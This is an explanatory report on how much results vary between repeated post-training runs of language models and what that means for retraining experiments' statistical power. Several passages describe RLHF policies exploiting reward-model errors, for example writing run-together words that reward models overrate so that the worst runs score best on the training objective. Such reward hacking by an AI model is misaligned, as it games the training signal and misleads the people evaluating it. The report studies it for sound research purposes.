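# Run-to-run variance in post-training and the statistical power of retraining experiments

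## What a retraining experiment is and why identical runs differ

Post-training is the stage of building a language model that follows pretraining. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue the text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the name, then continues with unrelated politics and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

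Post-training can also leave a model with unwanted habits, such as flattering users or refusing harmless requests. When researchers suspect that certain training examples produced a habit, they often run a retraining experiment. They relabel, remove or add examples, train again, and compare the new model with one trained on the unchanged data. But training is partly random, so two models can differ even when they were trained on the same data.

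### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the base model to predict those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This mostly teaches format, meaning that the model learns to answer a question and then stop.

Preference training works from comparisons. Labelers, human or AI, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those picks. The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption about how such picks come about, the probability that a labeler prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

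P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the picks in the dataset as probable as possible.

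In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then steers the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

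Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the reference copy, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could drift toward odd text that is unlike anything in the preference data and that the reward model scores unreliably.

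The same work introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). The RLHF goal has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward r(x, y) as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Developers can then minimize the resulting loss directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. Many recent recipes add a stage of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct, supplies the reward.

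### The claim and the comparison it needs

In an invented example, a chat model agrees with users' false claims on 30% of test prompts. A research team suspects that the preference data is the cause, relabels some of the pairs, repeats the training, and gets a model that agrees on 22%. The team concludes that the original labels caused the behavior.

A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, which produces one model. A seed is the number that initializes a run's random number generators. An arm is the set of all runs that use the same version of the data. The team in the example has two arms, relabeled and unchanged, with one run in each.

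To say that the new labels caused the lower agreement rate is to say that training with the old labels would have produced a higher one. Because training is random, each set of labels produces a distribution of agreement rates, and the claim holds if the average over many repeated runs is lower with the new labels than with the old. The effect size Δ is the true difference between the two averages, and the run-to-run standard deviation σ is the spread of scores across independent runs with the same labels. The team has seen only one run with each set of labels, and those two runs are informative only if σ is much smaller than the eight-point gap between them. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It rises with Δ and with the number of runs, and it falls as σ grows.

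In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Each of their conclusions had the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, therefore B is worse", which assumes that recipe A would score x again if retrained. They built five more training corpora in response to a disappointing result before they retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The score moved 7.7 points, more than any difference they had been interpreting. They argue that seed variation is the control condition for such an experiment because it shows how much results vary when only the seed changes.

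### Where the differences come from

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats every benchmark score as one realization of a random variable and traces the variation in scores to sources throughout the training pipeline. The list below gives the sources for post-training.

| Source | What it changes | Does a new post-training seed vary it? |
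|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | The base model's weights, through their random starting values and the sample of pretraining text | No |
| Data draw | Which prompts, model answers and preference pairs the run receives from the larger source | Only if the experimenter resamples |
| Initialization of new weights | The starting values of parts that post-training adds to the model | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and which come early or late | Usually |
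| Sampled outputs during RL | The answers the policy writes, and so the rewards that shape its next update | Usually |
| GPU nondeterminism | The last digits of sums inside the network | No; it varies by itself |
| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and β | No; the experimenter chooses them |

The pretraining run is the most expensive part to vary. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a fairly small language model, at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Most groups start every run from one downloaded base model, so both arms of the experiment share that model's peculiarities.

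A preference dataset is a sample, because the same labelers would have produced different pairs if given another batch of prompts. This data draw is easy to overlook because a dataset looks fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues imitate a fresh draw by bootstrapping, which means sampling from the existing dataset with replacement.

Post-training commonly adds new weights in two ways. A reward model typically starts as the supervised fine-tuned model plus one added layer that outputs the score. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) initialize this layer with random numbers. Many groups also train with LoRA, which saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small added matrices, some of which start at random values.

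Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every step. The policy samples its answers at random, those answers determine the update, and the updated policy samples the next answers. A chance difference early in a run can therefore change the data used in the rest of the run. DPO has no such loop because it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs.

GPUs, the chips that do most of the training, can produce different results from identical inputs because they split long sums into pieces and may add them in a varying order. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a common training library, lists several fast routines whose backward pass, the computation behind each weight update, is nondeterministic by default. Text generation has the same problem, because a server processes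 a prompt together with whatever other prompts have arrived, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test in which fifty trials with the model Qwen3-8B yielded as many as 18 different outputs, but only one when the order of addition was fixed. After the engineers also made training deterministic, two RL runs produced identical curves, though generation was about 34% slower on average. Determinism is useful for debugging, but it doesn't reduce σ, because it only makes a single draw repeatable.

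In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one weight in a small image classifier by the smallest amount the number format allows, then trained it exactly as before. After three passes through the data, its accuracy differed from the original's by ten percentage points. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about a tenth of a point. But across 100 runs, each with a different one-bit change, final accuracy varied roughly as much as it did when the initialization, the data order and everything else changed together. Training amplified disturbances to about the same level, whatever their origin.

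This result suggests that giving both arms the same seed may not cancel the randomness between them. Relabeling a single preference pair changes the weights by far more than one bit, so if post-training is as unstable as those classifiers, the two runs will diverge almost as if they had started from different seeds. Post-training may be more stable, since it starts from good weights and often moves them little, whereas Summers and Dinneen trained small networks from scratch. *LODESTAR* (2026), which uses RL to train a prompting component around a frozen language model, provides weak evidence of this. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, while runs with different training-data seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. But the same-seed figure comes from one repeat, and two runs can score similarly by chance.

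The word "seed" also covers different things in different papers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the seeds vary the data order, the LoRA initialization and the answers sampled during RL, while the training examples and hyperparameters stay fixed. In LODESTAR, they vary how the training questions are grouped and ordered. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, the seed set the weight initialization but was not passed to the routine that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the same examples in the same order. The paper describes the resulting spread as a lower bound. A reported "standard deviation over three seeds" thus covers only the rows of the table that the code varied, and readers often have to check an appendix to learn which ones those were.

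Hyperparameters differ from the other items because people choose them, usually after looking at results. Lambert describes the normal practice for a final model as sweeping the learning rate, running several seeds on the best settings, and keeping the strongest model. This is sensible when building a product, but it complicates experiments. If the original model in the running example was the best of a dozen runs and the relabeled model came from a single run, the two differ in how they were selected as well as in their labels.

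### Test-set error and run-to-run spread

Another error arises after training is over. The team scores each model on a finite set of prompts, and another set would have given another percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. For a yes-or-no score with average s on n independent prompts, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

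At s = 50% this comes to 5 points with 100 prompts, 1.6 points with 1,000 and 0.5 points with 10,000. Part of it comes from the choice of test prompts and part from randomness in sampling the model's answers. Averaging over several answers per prompt reduces only the sampling part.

For the score of a single run, the variance from training and the variance from testing add up:

variance of the score ≈ σ² + s(1 − s) / n

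Only the last term contains n. If σ is 3 points, the total standard deviation is 5.8 points with 100 prompts, 3.4 with 1,000 and 3.04 with 10,000, and no number of prompts will bring it below 3. A larger test set measures the existing model more precisely but gives no information about the model another run would have produced.

*The FID Lottery* (2026) demonstrates this with image generators, which researchers can train many times. Across 25 training runs, the spread in FID, a standard score of image quality, was 3.2 times the spread from drawing fresh images from one trained model. Drawing ten times as many images shrinks the sampling error by a factor of √10 but does not reduce the differences between runs. For language models trained on math problems, *Projected Distillation* (2026) estimates that the variation between training runs is roughly fifty times the variation from sampling.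 It therefore keeps separate error bars for training seeds, which produce different weights, and for evaluation seeds, which only resample answers from one set of weights. Even a small error bar over evaluation seeds can be irrelevant to a claim about training data, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

Ordinary significance tests have the same problem. Miller's formulas compare two fixed models, but even two runs on identical data produce different models, whose true scores will hardly ever be exactly equal. With enough prompts, the difference between almost any such pair will be statistically significant. That result is correct about the models but provides no evidence about the labels.

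Even runs with nearly identical scores can disagree on particular items. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. If a team finds specific prompts on which its relabeled model stopped agreeing with the user, changing the seed alone would probably have changed some answers too.

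More runs do not make up for a small test set. Averaging runs scored on the same prompts reduces σ's contribution and the errors specific to each run, but the error that comes from which prompts are in the test remains. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows this by splitting the variance into a shared part and a run-specific part. Using the same prompts for both arms removes some of the shared error from the comparison, because a prompt that gets agreement from nearly every model raises both averages by a similar amount.

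## How much reward models and RLHF policies differ between runs

σ depends heavily on what researchers measure. Reward models trained with different seeds reach almost the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but when they rank new answers, they often put different ones first, and the policies trained on them can behave differently. Two papers from 2023 and 2024 established this with models that are small by today's standards. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover newer methods, but most are based on only two to five runs.

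### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues built their 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and keeping news summaries true to the article. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 models of the largest size (3 billion parameters) matched the human label 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Across all nine combinations of task and size, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

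The reward models often disagreed, however, when they had to rank newly generated answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the 3B reward models with different pretraining runs picked the same summary 40% of the time. Two that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning seed agreed 57% of the time. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time. With 64 summaries, agreement fell to 26% for different pretraining runs and 43% for different fine-tuning seeds.

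Some of these disagreements are between summaries of nearly equal quality, since a set of 16 may contain several good ones. The difference in reward is a better measure of how much the disagreements matter. A reward model scored its own pick from 16 summaries 1.78 units above an average summary. Another model from the same pretraining run scored that pick 1.58 units above average, and a model from a different pretraining run scored it 1.35 units above. Most of the gain therefore remains when a different model does the scoring, but about a quarter of it disappears when that model comes from a different pretraining run.

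This problem is called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it reliably produces models that do well on data like the training data but behave differently from one another on other data. Suppose the longer summary in a preference dataset is usually also the more complete one. A reward model that tracks length and one that tracks completeness will then get similar accuracy on held-out pairs, but they will disagree about a long summary that leaves out the main point. Because the labels fit both functions about equally well, the seed determines which one training finds. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether two reward models are alike.

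Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers on which reward models disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 steps of RLHF on the summarization task, and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. The policy learns to write text that its own reward model scores highly, including text that this model overrates, and other reward models don't share all of those errors.

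Averaging several reward models removes some of their errors. When a single 3B reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model rated the selected summary above the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

The policies' habits also differed between runs. The team trained separate policies on five helpfulness reward models from different pretraining runs. For three of the five, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In six of the ten possible pairs of these policies, one reached this level and the other did not. A researcher who compared such a pair without knowing its history could easily conclude that someone had changed the training data. Other habits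 appeared in every run. All the summarization policies wrote much longer summaries after RLHF, and all the policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter and vaguer ones. So a habit can come from the data and procedure or from chance in one run, and a researcher can't tell which from a single policy.

### Small subsets and failed runs

Huang and colleagues trained every stage of the RLHF pipeline with four seeds on Pythia, an open family of language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was again to summarize Reddit posts. Overall reward-model accuracy varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points, but on individual batches of Reddit validation pairs the standard deviation reached 3.1 points. The spread was largest on news articles, which the reward models had not seen in training. On news pairs with one particular labeler-confidence rating,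 the 1B models' accuracy averaged 64.1% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

Two causes contribute to that last figure. News articles are an out-of-distribution test, meaning that they differ in kind from the training data, and the subset is small, so each pair on which a model changes its pick moves the accuracy a lot. Accuracy on all the news pairs together helps somewhat to separate the causes. For the 1B models, its standard deviation was 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 on the Reddit validation set. For the 6.9B models, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on news and 0.4 on Reddit. At the largest size, unfamiliar text alone did not make the models less consistent. Small subsets remain a concern because researchers who study one bad behavior often have only a few dozen prompts that can elicit it.

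The policies varied more. Huang and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Two of the 1B runs drifted to a KL divergence of about 50 and 85 from the starting model. With β at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 units from their reward, but their total training reward was still higher than that of the other runs. However, GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These two policies had begun to write long strings of words with no spaces between them, which the reward models scored highly.

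The two worst runs scored best on the training objective. Every run used the same data and learning rate. Because the seeds differed at all three stages, the result doesn't show whether the reward models or the reinforcement learning went wrong. It does show a limit of σ as a summary, because when most runs cluster together and a few fail badly, the average of a small arm depends mainly on whether it contains a failure.

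### When a difference in reward means something

Rewards from separate runs are hard to compare because part of each number is arbitrary. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so a model that gives two answers rewards of 3 and 1 makes the same prediction as one that gives them −7 and −9. Adding any constant C(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt x leaves every prediction, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The constant a model ends up with depends partly on its random initialization.

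This offset was large in Huang and colleagues' 2.8B models. The mean reward on the validation set was 0.925, with a standard deviation of 2.386 across the four seeds. Within a single model, the rewards for different summaries had a standard deviation of only about 1.4. A reward of 2 could therefore indicate an excellent summary with one model and a mediocre one with another.

In theory, the offset doesn't change the best policy in RLHF because it raises every answer to a prompt equally, but it can interact with other parts of the recipe. Huang and colleagues give a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that fails to end properly. This penalizes those summaries if ordinary ones score around 2, but favors them if ordinary ones score around −3. To avoid this, they shift each reward model so that the human-written summaries average zero. Eisenstein and colleagues needed a similar fix before they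 could take the median or minimum across reward models, so they added a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

Researchers can test whether reward models differ by more than a constant offset by measuring the variance of reward differences, since the offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google. They used pairs of answers from four groups of a standard benchmark (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and first computed the variance of the ten rewards for each preferred answer. The average variance was above 4 in every group, a standard deviation of about 2. They then subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's. The variance of this difference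 was still well above zero, so the ten models differed in how much higher they scored one answer than the other.

The paper describes the ten models as independently trained, but its appendix says that they share every layer except the last. The team trained one reward model, attached nine more output layers to it, froze everything else, and trained only the ten output layers for half a pass through the data. The shared layers should make the models more alike than ten full runs would be. The short training could make them less alike, because the output layers may still have been close to their random starting values. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 steps, the optimizer could move each weight by about 0.02 at most, and random starting values in a layer of that width are typically about as large. The experiment confirms that reward models trained on identical data can disagree by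 more than an offset, but it is a poor guide to the σ of full training runs.

In the same paper, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary PPO policies for each of seven pairings of a language model with a reward source, an unusually large number of repeated runs. In six of the pairings, the reward came from a large language model that rated the aesthetic value of a text from 1 to 100. Depending on the pairing, 18% to 48% of the policies scored below the model they started from.

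The absolute spread was tiny. In one pairing with the 7B model Mistral, the standard deviation across the 80 policies was about 0.42 points on the 100-point scale, and 36% of the policies scored below the starting model. If the scores were roughly normal, the average gain from training was only about 0.15 points, so even this small spread could obscure it. Some of the spread comes from testing, because each policy's score depends on the answers it happened to sample.

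### Repeated runs with newer methods

Much current reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward usually comes from an automatic check, so there may be no reward model whose errors could add to the variation between runs.

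Several papers repeat GRPO or similar training with different seeds. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) does so for math problems, and *QLPO* (2026) for models that reason at length before they answer. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests models on the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, and measures how often one attempt succeeds and how often at least one of 256 attempts does. *SD-Search* (2026) covers models that use a search engine, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers models that write code. *PRIOR* (2026) trains a 7B image-and-text model from two starting points, each produced by supervised fine-tuning on different examples. The table gives the spread across seeds, including some standard deviations calculated for this report from the scores of individual runs.

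| Source | What the score measures | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average accuracy, six math benchmarks | 3 | 50.0% | 0.4 |
| | Accuracy on the 2024 AIME alone | 3 | 25.1% | 1.2 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | AIME, one attempt | 3 | 8.2% | 0.6 |
| | AIME, any of 256 attempts | 3 | 45.2% | 2.3 |
| *QLPO*, 7B model | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | 3 | 68.7% | 0.5 |
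| | Length of response | 3 | 9,256 tokens | 1,076 |
| *SD-Search*, its RL baseline | Average share of exact answers | 5 | 40.4% | 0.8 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B model | Programs that pass all tests | 3 | 61.7% | 0.5 |
| | Programs that exceed time or memory limits | 3 | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| *PRIOR*, full fine-tuning data | Accuracy pooled over five benchmarks | 3 | 67.5% | 1.1 |
| *PRIOR*, alternative data | Accuracy pooled over five benchmarks | 3 | 69.6% | 0.2 |

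A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the true σ could be anywhere from half to about six times the reported value. The individual rows are therefore unreliable, but some patterns recur across them.

Average scores over five or six benchmarks usually differ by no more than a point or two between repeated runs, while scores on single benchmarks vary more. The ranking of runs can also depend on the metric. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the run with the lowest success rate on one attempt (7.6%) had the highest rate over 256 attempts (47.8%).

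Traits that the reward does not directly control seem to vary more between runs than the rewarded trait. In *QLPO*, the standard deviation was under 1% of the mean for accuracy and about 12% for response length. In the coding study, it was under 1% for programs that pass and about 8% for programs that run out of time or memory. Underspecification would produce this pattern, since many different policies can earn the same reward. The difference matters for retraining experiments, which often concern traits that nobody meant to train, such as flattery or needless refusal.

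The gap between seeds also depends on how often the model succeeds before training. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1B model on grade-school math with GRPO. When the prompt included three worked examples, the untrained model already solved 18% of the problems, and two seeds of the same method ended 0.2 to 1.8 points apart. When the prompt contained only the question, the model started at 0.23%, and one seed reached 8.9% while the other reached 1.3%. At a 0.23% success rate, a batch of 256 answers contains on average 0.6 correct ones, so what each run learned depended on which few correct answers happened to turn up first.

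*WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to find buttons and fields on a screen, started three GRPO runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The seed changed both the sampling and the choice of 8,000 prompts for each run, but the best and worst runs differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 points on three tests. Without the fine-tuned checkpoint, GRPO on a 2B model failed, and accuracy never rose above 30%.

Changing the data may change σ itself. The two arms in *PRIOR* had standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.19 points, but with three runs each, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Model size may also affect σ. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models and 0.2 to 0.5 for 32B models.

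Some recent results are less stable. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains language agents that keep reasoning while new information arrives, reports scores of 64 ± 6%, 73 ± 5% and 72 ± 12% on its three main measures across three GRPO runs. Its tests drew on only 200 tasks, so test error accounts for part of the spread. The best seed scored 72%, 80% and 80%, so training only that seed would have made the method look much stronger.

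Fewer recent measurements use a learned reward model, which is closer to classic RLHF. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained one such policy twice. The two runs were within 2.1 points of each other on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they differed by 4 points. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO with 17 reward models that differed in base model, training data and settings. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a suite of nine tasks. All the reasonably good reward models raised that average to about 60, although the reward models' own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. However, results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family branch than the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt.

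Large differences between reward models can therefore fail to show up in a policy's average benchmark score. This is consistent with the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues, who looked at which answers the models prefer and at habits such as list-writing, which math, coding and knowledge tasks would hardly register. *RewardBench 2* also reports the best checkpoint over various settings, which hides bad runs. For its 120 newly trained reward models, it likewise lists the top model for each combination of base model and data, so those scores don't include the spread between seeds.

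Seed measurements are even scarcer for DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared two seeds for three early variants of its method at 1B and found similar win rates, then used one seed for its main results. Huang and colleagues used four seeds at each of three model sizes to compare DPO policies with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs in the same order. They treated each DPO policy as an implicit reward model, using the formula that expresses reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The DPO version was less accurate on the validation pairs in every case.

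### How much the settings matter

Hyperparameters can change results far more than the seed does. The KL coefficient β is the clearest example, and its best value depends on the rest of the setup. Eisenstein and colleagues trained helpfulness policies at several values of β and scored them with a larger reward model. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.025 raised the average score from 1.59 to 2.32 for policies trained with a 3B reward model, but reduced it from 1.43 to −0.35 for those trained with a 220M one. A weaker KL penalty lets the policy learn more from a good reward model, but also lets it exploit more of the errors in a poor one.

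DPO shows the same dependence. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 19.2% to 8.7%, and raising it to 0.8 cut the win rate to 6.6%. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) found the opposite on math problems, using preference pairs that the model created by judging its own answers. The model solved 5.06% of the test problems at a β of 0.1 and 13.56% in the best configuration, which had a β of 5. The higher β probably helped because the self-made labels were noisy and staying close to the reference model limited the damage. On an easier task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found only modest differences across values of β and the learning rate.

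Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied both settings jointly for five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6B to 14B. They scored chat quality in Elo points, where the gap between two models gives a win probability. In a grid of 16 configurations at 4B, the best beat the worst by about 295 points, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons. The whole benefit of DPO over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst configurations fell below the supervised model. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the range is seed noise, but noise alone would spread 16 runs over 295 points only if σ were more than 80 points.

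The learning rate can also determine whether training stays stable. In a single-seed sweep, Hou's GRPO model ended at 52.6% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.00001. At three times that rate, accuracy rose to 47.8% by step 30 and then fell to 37.2% by step 80. At about a third of 0.00001, it reached 45.4% and was still improving when training stopped.

Reward whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, so that the updates don't depend on the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues found that whitening lowered their policies' win rates and made the summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the difference in length largely explains the lower win rates.

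GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, and Hou tried four variants of this normalization with two seeds each. The averages ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and Hou attributes the differences to seed noise. Seed noise is a reasonable explanation for the best variant's lead over the standard method, which was 0.3 points with one seed and 1.8 with the other. It is a less convincing explanation for the full 4-point range, which is more than twice the largest gap between two seeds of the same variant.

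The effects of both the seed and the data depend on training length. One of Hou's two longer runs peaked at step 150 and lost 3.3 points by step 200, while the other scored highest at the end, so the gap between them depends on when the experimenter stops. In *Where and What to Reward?*, policies trained with different prompts and rewards scored anywhere from 7.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, a coding test, after one pass through the data, but their coding scores were similar from the fifth pass on. The early gap mostly reflected how quickly each policy had picked up the expected answer format, so a team that stopped after one pass could have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in what the data teaches.

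The best settings can also change with the data. Mahadik and colleagues repeated nine configurations with a second preference dataset, changing nothing else. At 8B and 14B, the configuration that was best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine on the second. A retraining experiment normally uses the same settings for both arms, and those settings were usually tuned on the unchanged data, so the relabeled arm may do worse simply because the settings no longer suit it. This risk is probably small when only a few percent of the pairs are relabeled, which is a much milder change than switching datasets, but it grows with the share of the data that changes.

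## The view that single-run results are mostly noise

Many published comparisons of post-training data use only one run per arm. Some researchers conclude that such comparisons establish little unless the effect is large, because a change of seed alone could have produced the reported difference. They point to findings that their own authors had believed but that disappeared when the runs were repeated, and to how researchers choose which results to publish.

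### Earlier warnings

This complaint predates chatbots and began in deep reinforcement learning, where agents learn video games or simulated movement by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons on Atari games often relied on a handful of runs, and that some conclusions weakened once they computed proper confidence intervals for the scores.

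Language researchers had the same problem with BERT, an early pretrained model that they fine-tuned separately for each task. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT hundreds of times on each of four tasks, changing only the seed. Their best runs scored well above the results earlier papers had reported for the same model. A team that tried many seeds for its own method and one for the baseline could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from trying more seeds.

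The warnings did not change practice much. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Bethard of 85 language-processing papers, in which more than half used seeds in a risky way and 24 relied on a single fixed seed. The risk depends heavily on the task. In their own five-seed experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a large dataset of paired questions but 18.2 points on a small reasoning dataset, where the mean was 69.6%. A spread that wide probably means that some runs learned the task and others barely did.

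### Three runs that differed only in their seed

The most direct evidence from current post-training comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments on Greek reasoning. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small share of its weights for each token, on Greek examples of worked reasoning. To score it, they averaged its results in math, commonsense and logic across 1,000 Greek questions. They then trained one configuration with three seeds, which changed only LoRA's starting values and the order of the data. They generated answers by always taking the most probable next token, so sampling added no noise to the scores.

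| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of letters in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

Across seeds, the standard deviation was 4.4 points and the range was 7.7 points. The largest effect the pair had measured by comparing single runs was 6.3 points, smaller than that range. The data no longer supported five conclusions they had already written down.

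Two runs scored about 76 and one scored much lower, so the spread looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. The logic score differs by 20.6 points between seeds 42 and 43, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between their averages. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two kinds barely changed. The model had mostly switched its default answer from "true" to "unknown".

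A test without this weakness might have shown a smaller σ, so 4.4 points is a poor estimate for accuracy in general. It is also imprecise, because with three runs the 95% interval for σ extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The model's design may also add to the variance, since a different seed can send training examples through different experts, and the pair did not test a dense model. But sycophancy is also a default answer of this kind, so a model that is almost evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing with a user could plausibly swing between runs in the same way.

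One of the overturned beliefs concerned data selection. Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored each reasoning example for signs of real exploration, such as noticing and correcting a mistake, and trained on the 15,607 best. They had predicted that this set would beat a random sample of the same size by more than 2 points. The selected examples gave 69.5, the random ones 69.0, and all 62,562 examples 69.5. The experiment is too noisy to support the pair's conclusion that selection does nothing. Each score comes from one run, and with σ at 4.4 the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, so a true benefit of several points could easily have gone unseen.

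One accuracy effect, however, was statistically significant. Some of the project's models trained only on examples with reasoning, while others also went through a second phase that mixed in about 59,000 ordinary conversations. The six models without the second phase averaged 73.6 and the nine with it averaged 66.7, a gap of 6.9 points. The pair used a permutation test, which measures how often a gap this large would appear if the labels "with" and "without" were assigned at random. Only about four of the 5,005 ways to divide 15 models into groups of six and nine give a gap as large, so p = 0.0008.

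That p-value assumes the 15 models are otherwise interchangeable, but they came from several versions of the training data. When the pair compared models only within the same version, 16 arrangements remained and the real one ranked second, so p rose to 0.125. The lowest p this stricter test could give was 0.0625. The effect may also be specific to Qwen, because the order reversed for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (62.5 without the second phase, 68.1 with it), though each of those scores comes from a single run.

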